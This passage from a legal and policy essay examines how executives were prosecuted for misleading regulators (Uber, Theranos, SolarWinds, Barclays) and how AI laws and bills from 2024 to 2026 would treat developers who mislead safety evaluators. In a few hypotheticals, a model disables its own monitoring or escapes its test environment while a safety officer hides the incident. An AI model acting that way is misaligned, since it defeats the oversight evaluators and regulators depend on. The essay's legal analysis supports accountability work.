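Prosecutors charged Forkner in 2021 with defrauding the airlines that had bought the aircraft, not with lying to a federal agency, a separate crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that the engineers had never told him about the change and that he thought what he saw was a simulator fault. In March 2022 a Texas jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him on all four remaining counts.

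Jurors do not give reasons for their verdicts, but the message had an obvious weakness as evidence, because if Forkner had misled the FAA "unknowingly", he had not lied at the time. Prosecutors therefore had to convince the jury that he understood what he had seen in the simulator and then chose to hide it. A year earlier, in an agreement with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution, Boeing had admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived the evaluation group. Boeing had reasons to sign that did not apply to Forkner, and its admission did not prove his guilt.

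Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, faced only a civil case. The SEC found that he had negligently misled investors, in breach of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, by assuring them after the first crash that the aircraft was safe. He settled for $1 million in 2022 without admitting or denying the findings.

### Hiding a breach during an investigation

Joe Sullivan became chief security officer of Uber in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating how the company protected personal data. The FTC had opened the investigation after a hacker used a login key found in publicly posted code to download drivers' details in 2014. Sullivan gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security, testified about the company's use of encryption and supervised at least two of Uber's written statements.

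In October 2016 hackers breached Uber again in almost the same way. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *USA v. Sullivan*, McKeown (2025) recounts that they found similar keys in Uber's private code repository and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. The drivers' data was unencrypted. The hackers also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

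Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and a few colleagues traced the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which rewards researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely described the theft as research. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but kept the matter from Uber's general counsel.

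Sullivan's earlier statements about encryption may have been honest when he made them. But after the breach he left them uncorrected and approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. He and his team had discussed that he had just testified on the subject, and expected news of the breach to "play very badly". This evidence was much stronger than that against Forkner, because it showed what Sullivan knew before he approved the new statements.

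In 2017 he also misled Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, telling him about the hack but falsely saying that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing a federal agency proceeding and of misprision of a felony. Obstruction requires proof that the defendant knew of the proceeding and corruptly tried to influence or impede it. Misprision means knowing that someone has committed a serious crime and concealing it. The judge sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation and warned that future defendants in similar cases should expect prison.

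On appeal, Sullivan argued that jurors might have convicted him for staying silent, although he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. McKeown did not decide whether that would have been a crime. Uber itself had a duty to disclose the breach, as Sullivan conceded, and federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to commit an offence, so an officer can be guilty of hiding something that only the company had to disclose. McKeown reasoned that any jury that believed Sullivan withheld the information to influence the FTC must also have found that he caused Uber to break its duty.

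Sullivan also claimed he believed the agreement made the hackers' access lawful. The judges answered that Uber could not authorise a break-in after the event, and that jurors could reasonably conclude Sullivan knew the hack was a felony because he had been a federal prosecutor in a unit that handled computer crime. By contrast, Prabhat Goyal's accounting expertise had proved nothing, because prosecutors had not shown that Goyal saw anything wrong.

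The Ninth Circuit upheld both of the former Uber security officer's convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case in November. The Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026). The obstruction charge depended on the FTC's open investigation. METR and other private evaluators don't conduct government investigations, so hiding an incident only from them would not be the same crime.

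### Selling a technology that did not work

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed that its device could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The device never performed more than about a dozen kinds of test for patients, and Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes told investors otherwise and sent some of them reports that praised the technology and carried the logo of the drug company Pfizer, which had not written or approved them.

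Holmes testified that she had believed in the technology. She admitted adding the logo herself and said she wished she had done it differently. A belief that a device will one day work is hard to disprove, but the logo was a false statement that its owner had already endorsed the device.

In January 2022 a jury convicted Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes on four counts of fraud and conspiracy against investors, acquitted her on four counts relating to patients and could not agree on three others. Another jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, of defrauding both investors and patients. Holmes and Balwani were sentenced to 135 and 155 months respectively, as CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes* reported.

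The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of Holmes and Balwani in February 2025, along with an order to repay $452 million. Nguyen (2025) wrote the opinion in *USA v. Holmes*. One dispute concerned testimony by Kingshuk Das, a former laboratory director at Theranos, that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use". The judges agreed that the trial court had admitted his testimony improperly but thought the mistake harmless, Courthouse News reported. Nguyen issued an amended opinion in December with the same result. A judge later took a year off Holmes's sentence because the sentencing guidelines had changed, and Balwani asked the Supreme Court in June 2026 to review his conviction, according to Law360's *USA v. Holmes et al*.

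In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC also sued him. Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to use artificial intelligence to complete purchases automatically on any retailer's website, and Saniger raised more than $40 million for it. Prosecutors and the SEC allege that he told investors the app worked without human help except in unusual cases, when its automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors, many of them at a call centre in the Philippines, were entering the orders manually.

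Prosecutors allege, but have not proved, that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff to keep it secret. Proving this would help them show that he knew the figure. It would also give investors a better excuse for missing the truth, since someone testing the app would have seen orders going through but could not easily have told who was placing them.

### A security chief and a page on his company's website

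Holmes and Saniger ran their companies and raised the money themselves. In October 2023 the SEC brought a fraud case against a security specialist, Timothy Brown, and his employer, SolarWinds, a Texas software company. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024) describes this as the first time the SEC had charged a head of security individually over alleged cybersecurity violations.

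SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government has linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in Orion updates in 2020, and thousands of customers installed them. SolarWinds announced the attack, known as Sunburst, that December. Its shares had fallen about 35% by the end of the month.

SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website since before its stock market flotation in 2018. The statement told customers that the company limited each employee's access to what the job required, enforced strong passwords and followed recognised security standards. The SEC alleged that Brown, then vice-president of security and architecture, had approved the statement and helped to circulate it. In its *Complaint*, the SEC accused him and the company of concealing poor security from customers as well as investors.

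To show knowledge, the SEC quoted internal documents, several of them Brown's own. SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023) gives these examples:

- In 2018 an engineer warned in a presentation, which Brown received, that an intruder using the remote access system could do almost anything unnoticed until it was too late.
- The same year, Brown wrote in a presentation that the state of security left critical assets "very vulnerable". In 2019 he wrote that access to critical systems was "inappropriate".
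- In June 2020, while investigating an attack on a customer, he wrote that the company's own systems were "not that resilient".
- A document that he and others received in September 2020 warned that engineers could no longer keep up with the number of security problems being found.

Brown had also signed sub-certifications about security controls before SolarWinds filed its reports. The SEC did not sue the chief executive who had signed the filings.

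SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the claims.

| What the SEC attacked | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement | Survived against both SolarWinds and Brown | Specific claims about access and passwords contradicted what Brown allegedly knew |
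| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | General praise of the company's security, too vague for an investor to rely on |
| Risk warnings in SEC filings | Dismissed | The warnings were already stark, and two incidents at customers did not oblige SolarWinds to revise them |
| The first announcement of Sunburst | Dismissed | It gave a fair picture of what the company knew days after discovering the attack |
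| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law concerns financial accounting, not protection against hackers |
| Disclosure controls | Dismissed | SolarWinds had a working system for reporting incidents upwards, and mistakes in using it did not make it defective |

The claims about the Security Statement survived largely because it was specific. It is much easier to show that a company is wrong about whether ordinary employees hold administrator rights than about whether it takes security "seriously". The SEC alleged that many ordinary employees held those rights for years. One password was "solarwinds123". Engelmayer also rejected the argument that the page was meant only for customers, because investors could read it too and security mattered greatly to a company that sold software for running other organisations' networks.

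A statement drafted for someone other than investors can still lead to a claim under Rule 10b-5 if the company publishes it and investors would care about it. This could affect AI developers. A private letter to an evaluator would not ordinarily reach investors, but an assurance printed in the evaluator's public report might.

One of the SEC's allegations was that a SolarWinds employee lied privately to a cybersecurity firm in October 2020. The firm had been attacked through Orion, and its staff asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything similar. The employee said it had not, although another customer had reported a similar attack months earlier, and then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." The SEC used the exchange to argue, unsuccessfully, that the company's risk warnings were out of date, but it did not sue the employee.

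The parties told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, which the SEC's commissioners still had to approve. Instead of settling, the SEC dropped the whole case on 20 November and agreed never to sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the same conduct. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) records that neither side paid the other and that the defendants gave up any right to recover their legal fees from the government.

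In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described the dismissal as discretionary and said it did not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the parties did not explain what had changed since July. The SEC's new chairman and new Republican majority that year may have mattered, but the evidence gathered since 2024 may also have looked weaker than the complaint's allegations.

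No court therefore decided whether Brown deceived anyone. Other judges may follow Engelmayer's ruling but don't have to. Brown had spent two years defending himself against a fraud charge.

### Britain's named managers

British financial regulators do not need to prove fraud, a victim or a loss to punish an executive for misleading them. Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to establish which banker was responsible for what. It took effect for banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators must approve senior managers before they start work, and the firm must file a statement of each manager's responsibilities.

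When a firm breaks a rule, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if it shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. As under the American responsible-officer doctrine, the duty comes with the manager's position, but she is liable only if she was at fault, and the penalty is not criminal. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulators.

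Separate conduct rules require managers to act with integrity and to be open with regulators. Senior managers must also volunteer information that the FCA would reasonably expect to receive. Sullivan's argument that he had no personal duty to disclose would fail under these rules. FCA rules also forbid firms from paying their employees' fines or insuring against them, so individuals must pay the fines themselves.

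The best-known case concerns Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021. In 2019 the FCA asked the bank about his links with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Barclays replied by letter that Staley had not had a close relationship with Epstein and that their last contact was well before he joined the bank. Staley read and approved the letter but did not write it.

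Staley's emails contradicted both statements. He had called Epstein one of his most cherished friends, and the two were in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015. The FCA obtained the emails from JPMorgan, his former employer. In 2023 it decided to ban him from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million.

Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions. He argued that the bank's letter had addressed the narrower question of whether he had known of Epstein's crimes, and that people can disagree about what makes a relationship "close". In June 2025 the tribunal found that he had acted without integrity, even though somebody else had drafted and sent the letter. It upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million. A private investor suing Staley in the United States would have faced the rule in *Janus* (2011)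 that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement counts as having made it.

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies a similar idea to internet companies and adds criminal penalties. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from social networks and search engines about how they protect users, and can require them to name a senior manager who can ensure a proper answer. A company commits a crime if it ignores the demand, destroys the information, or knowingly or recklessly gives a materially false answer. The named manager is then guilty too, unless she took all reasonable steps to prevent the offence. The maximum sentence for a false answer is two years in prison.

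A manager could therefore go to prison without lying or knowing that anyone had lied. Suppose an engineer invents figures on how quickly a platform removes illegal videos, and the company recklessly sends them to Ofcom. The named manager would need to show what she had done to get the figures checked. Ofcom had not announced the prosecution of any named manager by the end of 2025, so no court had explained how much checking is enough. The offence covers answers to formal demands from Ofcom, and Parliament has not extended it to what AI developers tell the AI Security Institute in voluntary tests.

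### Who was pursued, and on what evidence

Parnell, Holmes, Saniger and Staley were chief executives, while Schmidt, Forkner, Sullivan and Brown were specialists at large companies. The difference seems to depend on who makes the statements. The founder of a small company pitches to investors in person, but a large manufacturer sends a pilot or an emissions manager to the regulator. At an AI developer, the head of safety or the person who manages relations with evaluators is in much the same position as those specialists. Of the specialists' chief executives, American prosecutors charged only Volkswagen's over the same deception, and they never brought him to court. Kalanick had heard about the hackers' agreement from Sullivan but faced no charges.

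Schmidt went to prison, Sullivan got probation, a jury acquitted Forkner, and the SEC dropped its case against Brown. Messages or presentations played a large part in each case, so incriminating documents alone were not enough for the authorities to win. Timing mattered more. Sullivan's team wrote about the breach before he approved false statements, and Schmidt knew about the software before he met the Californian official. Forkner's message was about statements he had already made, which he described as an honest mistake.

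Nearly all of the claims that led to punishment could also be checked, such as whether a laboratory had tested the peanuts or whether Uber had encrypted the data. Engelmayer dismissed the charges over vaguer statements about SolarWinds' security before anyone had to prove what Brown believed. Staley's case is a partial exception because "close" is a matter of judgement, although his emails left little doubt that the word applied.

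These cases are not a representative sample, so they don't show how often executives who lie are caught or punished. Prosecutors prefer cases they expect to win, so they tend to charge people who left written evidence. Suppose 100 officers mislead an outside body, 20 of the lies come to light, and prosecutors charge the five officers who discussed theirs by email. Every defendant will have written a damning email, even though most of the 100 officers may never have done so.

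Chance also strongly affected who was pursued. Schmidt was arrested during a holiday in Florida, while Winterkorn stayed in Germany. Uber replaced its chief executive, and the new one looked into the breach. Salmonella makes people ill within days, so investigators could trace the outbreak to a factory while the records still existed. If the contaminated peanuts had harmed nobody, Parnell's certificates would still have been false, but his customers would probably have gone on filing them.

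## AI laws and bills from 2024 to 2026: who must sign and who is penalised

Lawmakers drafting rules for AI developers have mostly chosen to regulate the company alone, rather than copy the Sarbanes-Oxley signature, the ban on misleading auditors or Britain's named managers. In 2024, California's legislature considered a bill that would have exposed a senior officer to prison for lying about a model's compliance. Legislators removed that penalty before the final vote, and the governor vetoed the bill. California and New York have since passed laws that fine developers for false safety statements. A detailed bill in Congress would require signatures from auditors rather than from the developer's executives.

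### California's vetoed signature

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan.

Early versions also required each developer to send a new state agency a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. In California, perjury means wilfully stating as true a material matter that one knows to be false, and the maximum sentence is normally four years in prison. The state's penal code also treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who certified full compliance without checking could therefore have faced prosecution if the certificate was false.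 Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is less strict because it lets officers certify a report's accuracy "based on the officer's knowledge".

Critics, including the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. Wiener replied that the perjury clause punished lying to the government, not making a wrong prediction. But in August 2024 he accepted amendments that removed the clause and the planned agency. He said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that civil penalties would deter lying well enough.

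The final bill still required an officer of the same rank to sign a yearly statement of compliance to the state's attorney general. She had to describe how she had verified compliance, including the documents she had reviewed, the tests behind the statement and any outsiders she had relied on. As with the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate on internal controls, an officer who described checks she had never made could not have blamed a subordinate.

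However, the final bill set no penalty for the officer who signed. The attorney general could seek a fine from the developer, but only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the main remedy for a false statement was a court order. Fines were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, with a higher cap for repeat violations.

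Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. He did not cite the officer's signature or the deleted perjury clause as a reason.

### Bans on false safety statements

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

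SB 53 does not require an officer to certify any of this. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

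The exception covers a false statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a head of safety says that a model's filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. He believes the figure, but it comes from a test that any competent colleague would have seen was broken. He spoke in good faith, but his statement may not have been reasonable. California can therefore penalise a developer for some careless false statements, so the standard is closer to negligence than to scienter.

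The ban's wording also does not limit who receives the statement, so a private letter to METR seems to count as much as a page on the developer's website. Of the state laws passed so far, this is probably the closest to a rule against misleading evaluators. A developer could still argue that a transparency law covers only what companies tell the public and the state.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The fine applies only to large developers, although the first part of the ban also covers smaller ones. An officer who writes a false letter faces no fine under SB 53, but she is more likely to be exposed because the law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities.

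New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began with a different standard of fault. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents it required. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments largely replaced the text with California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it penalises the developer but not its officers.

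Illinois has gone further on auditing. Its legislature passed a frontier-model bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill's annual audits start in 2028. In each audit, the company will have to answer an outside auditor's questions about its safety practices, so companies will make more representations whether or not anyone has to sign them.

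### Bills about the people who check

Some state measures regulate evaluators or reward developers for using them. SB 813, which California senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Because this defence could save a developer a great deal of money, it would create a stronger reason to mislead the certifier than a voluntary test does. The company would have received the defence, and its officers would have benefited only indirectly.

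Another California bill from 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. It would do little about clients who deceive their auditors.

Connecticut chose to pilot independent verification, which could show what developers tell verifiers before the state decides how to punish false answers. The state also adopted a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed it despite a letter from the industry group CCIA asking for a veto.

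### Fines for misleading European authorities

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only enacted law discussed here with a penalty written specifically for misleading an outside assessor. For some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools, the company may need approval from a notified body, a private testing organisation that a national government has designated. Article 99(5) sets a fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a notified body or a national authority in reply to a request. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. (Smaller companies pay the lower of the two.)

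Article 99(5) does not require proof that the company knew the information was wrong. When authorities set the fine, they consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The words "in reply to a request" narrow the rule considerably, because they seem to exclude a false assurance that a company volunteers.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots. Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU AI Act has allowed it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, while the largest fine under SB 53 for a single false statement is $1 million.

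The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and can fine a provider that refuses them access. But METR and Apollo Research are not notified bodies, and they do not act for the Commission when they test a model under a private contract. A false answer given only to them falls outside both articles, though it could fall under Article 101 if the company later repeats it to the Commission.

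Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, people with legal authority to represent a provider must answer the European Commission's requests for information. Lawyers may answer for their clients, but the clients remain fully responsible if the information is wrong. For a high-risk system, the provider must also draw up a declaration of conformity that includes the signatory's name, function and signature. The signatory signs on the provider's behalf, and the provider assumes responsibility. The Act sets no fine for an officer who signs a false declaration.

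### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It grew out of a discussion draft from June, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), duties increase with the size of the developer:

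- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents to the government.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a frontier AI framework and pay an outside auditor to check every year whether it follows it.
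- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by government, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive the incident reports and license the IVOs, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

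Section 4(e) contains the bill's main ban on false statements. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in its transparency report, or convey a false impression, about anything the report must cover. The report must cover, among other things, the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which it used a third party. Like SB 53, the bill exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

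The exception matters much less here than in California. SB 53 has no knowledge requirement, so the exception protects developers who were honest and careful. Section 4(e) already excludes honest mistakes because it covers only statements the developer knew were inaccurate. The exception might still help a company that deliberately rounds a figure, or describes a safeguard imprecisely so that attackers can't learn how it works. A company whose officers carelessly believe a flawed test result would violate California's rule but not section 4(e).

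The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a new violation. The bill doesn't specify whether a false report breaks the law for as long as it stays online. If a court decided that it does, a report left up for 60 days could lead to fines of up to $60 million. The bill also doesn't define whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

Officers do not face this fine, because the bill defines a frontier developer as "an entity". The only individuals at the company that the bill mentions are a few contacts listed in a registration statement, which large developers must file each year. A company that submits false information in this statement owes $10,000 a day, even if it made an honest mistake, but the statement covers matters such as the company's address and main shareholders, not safety.

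### Auditors who sign for what they were told

The bill requires personal signatures only from people outside the company. The lead auditor signs the yearly compliance audit and certifies its results. The IVO's assessment is due at least every six months, and the lead partner must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The partner also certifies that the IVO was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the regulations.

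Her certificate lacks the "based on my knowledge" wording that protects a chief executive under Section 302, so she vouches without qualification for a report that may depend on what the developer told her. Nobody at the developer has to give her the equivalent of a management representation letter.

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts in its reports and opinions. It sets no fine for breaking this rule, but the government would have to revoke the IVO's licence if it found that the IVO had failed in its duties. Most victims of a catastrophe could not sue the IVO, which would be immune unless someone proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. An honest lead partner whom a developer deceived would therefore face little risk in court, although her organisation could still lose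 its licence over a model that proved too dangerous.

The Under Secretary might be able to require an officer, such as the chief executive, to sign developers' submissions without a new law, because she could prescribe the form of the submissions and demand additional information in some of them. She could not use those powers to create a fine or a prison sentence that Congress had not authorised.

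### How far the bill forbids lying to a verifier

No clause in the bill expressly prohibits a developer from misleading its auditor or IVO, but several duties come close. One requires the developer to give both timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. If an IVO asks for all incident reports and the company hides one, it has broken this rule and can be fined up to $1 million a day.

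That rule is harder to apply to a lie when the company has given full access. Suppose the company hands over all of its logs, and an officer tells the IVO in an interview that they contain no serious incidents, though she knows that one records a model disabling its own monitoring. The IVO has access to that record, and her lie only makes the IVO less likely to find it. SEC Rule 13b2-2 would cover a comparable lie to a financial auditor.

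The bill's most relevant rules apply after an assessment has found faults. If the developer receives a critical report on 1 March, it has until 15 March to give the IVO a written description of how it has fixed or will fix them. The IVO then has a week to issue a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report, which includes the IVO's opinion and a summary of its main findings.

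Section 5(p) penalises a developer for any material misrepresentation or omission in that last document. It has no knowledge requirement and no good-faith exception, so on its face even an honest mistake could lead to a fine. It doesn't directly cover the description that the developer sent to the IVO two weeks earlier. But a lie in that description could lead the IVO to approve a repair that never happened, and the developer would then forward that approval to the government. The Attorney General could argue that the forwarded report was materially misleading, and that an invented repair is not the description of actions that the bill requires.

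Another provision requires the IVO to tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days if it later concludes that a representation in a post-assessment report has become inaccurate or is materially misleading.

Evidence for such a case would come mostly from documents, but the bill's list of duties that carry a fine seems to contain a drafting error. The list includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and imposes no duty on developers. It omits subsection (l), which contains the duty to keep assessment records for five years. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, the government would have no clear way to fine a developer for destroying the records behind a disputed assessment.

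The June draft also included protections for employees who report wrongdoing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July bill has none. California's protections would probably remain in force if the bill passed, since whistleblowing is not among the subjects it would bar states from regulating.

### The bill's only crime

Individuals can be defendants under section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Anyone who knows of an order and helps the developer break it can face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of violation.

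Section 8(m)(3) adds a criminal penalty for anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation. The maximum is ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. A chief executive who received an order to stop using a model but told her engineers to keep running it on internal projects could go to prison, even if she never ran it herself.

The crime is disobeying the Secretary's order, so it does not cover a lie that keeps the Secretary from issuing one. An IVO must refer a developer to the Secretary within 72 hours if it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If a head of safety deceives the IVO into deciding otherwise, the Secretary may never issue an order. The crime also does not cover a lie that gets an existing order lifted, because the developer does not violate an order that is no longer in force. General federal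 law on false statements might still apply to what the head of safety told the government.

### What would happen to state laws

The July version of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The transparency category covers disclosures to a state, the public or any "other person", which is broad enough to include an evaluator. The bill would therefore probably override SB 53's ban on false statements, although lawyers could dispute whether an existing law imposes "new" obligations. The federal replacement would be narrower, since section 4(e) covers only knowing falsehoods in the transparency report.

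States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California is suing OpenAI under such laws, so a suit like this might survive.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline under which any state law more protective than the federal one would remain in force, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Neither account mentions officers having to sign anything or facing penalties.

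LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk framework, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

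### A duty of care and a voluntary promise

The Senate has discussed a less specific approach, a duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a few senators were still trying to pass AI legislation but had almost no chance of doing so before the midterm elections. A duty of care concerns what a company does, so a developer could breach it without saying anything false. A false statement to an evaluator might still be good evidence of a breach, because it would suggest that the company knew its precautions were inadequate. Whether an officer could be sued would depend on whether the law placed the duty on individuals as well as companies.

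The leaders of the largest developers personally signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for both internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as signatories. An executive who signed the accord and then misled an auditor would break a promise to the President but face no penalty under it.

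### One false letter under each law

In statement (b) of the hypothetical letter, the developer claims to have disclosed every incident it knows of. The head of safety could know that a model escaped its test environment last month, leave this out and sign.

In California, his employer could owe up to $1 million if the ban covers private letters. The result in New York would probably be similar once its Act takes effect. In Europe, the company could be fined if the letter answered a request from a notified body or a public authority, but not if it volunteered the letter to a private evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend largely on whether the evaluator had asked for the incident records, because omitting them would then breach the access rule. He would owe nothing personally under any of these provisions.

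It would be harder to penalise even the company for statement (c), that the safeguards reduce risk to an acceptable level. The FRONTIER Act defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives an IVO a criterion to apply, but leaves open how to value the benefits.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Statements covered | Who signs | Fault required | Maximum penalty | Is an officer personally exposed? |
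|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | Amended in August 2024 | Yearly certificate of compliance | Chief technology officer or more senior officer | Wilful and knowing falsehood | Four years in prison | Yes |
| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yearly statement of compliance | Same | None specified | Fine based on training cost, only for actual harm or an imminent threat; otherwise mainly a court order | No specific penalty |
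| California's SB 53 | In force | Any material statement on catastrophic risk or on following the framework | No officer | None, but an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much as in California | No officer | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Enacted | Replies to notified bodies and national authorities | No signature required on replies | None; intent or negligence affects the amount | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | No |
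| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force | Replies to the Commission about general-purpose models | Authorised representatives reply for the company | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No |
| FRONTIER Act, transparency report | In committee | Risk assessments and other required subjects | No officer | Knowledge | $1 million per violation per day | No |
| FRONTIER Act, post-assessment report | In committee | The developer's report to the government after an IVO assessment | The IVO's lead partner signs the opinion inside it | None | $1 million per violation per day | No |
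| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | In committee | None: the offence is breaking an order | No officer | Wilfulness for the crime | Ten years in prison and $1 million per violation | Yes |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | No binding rule on statements | Chief executives signed the accord itself | Not applicable | None | No |

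## How general law would treat an AI officer who misled an evaluator

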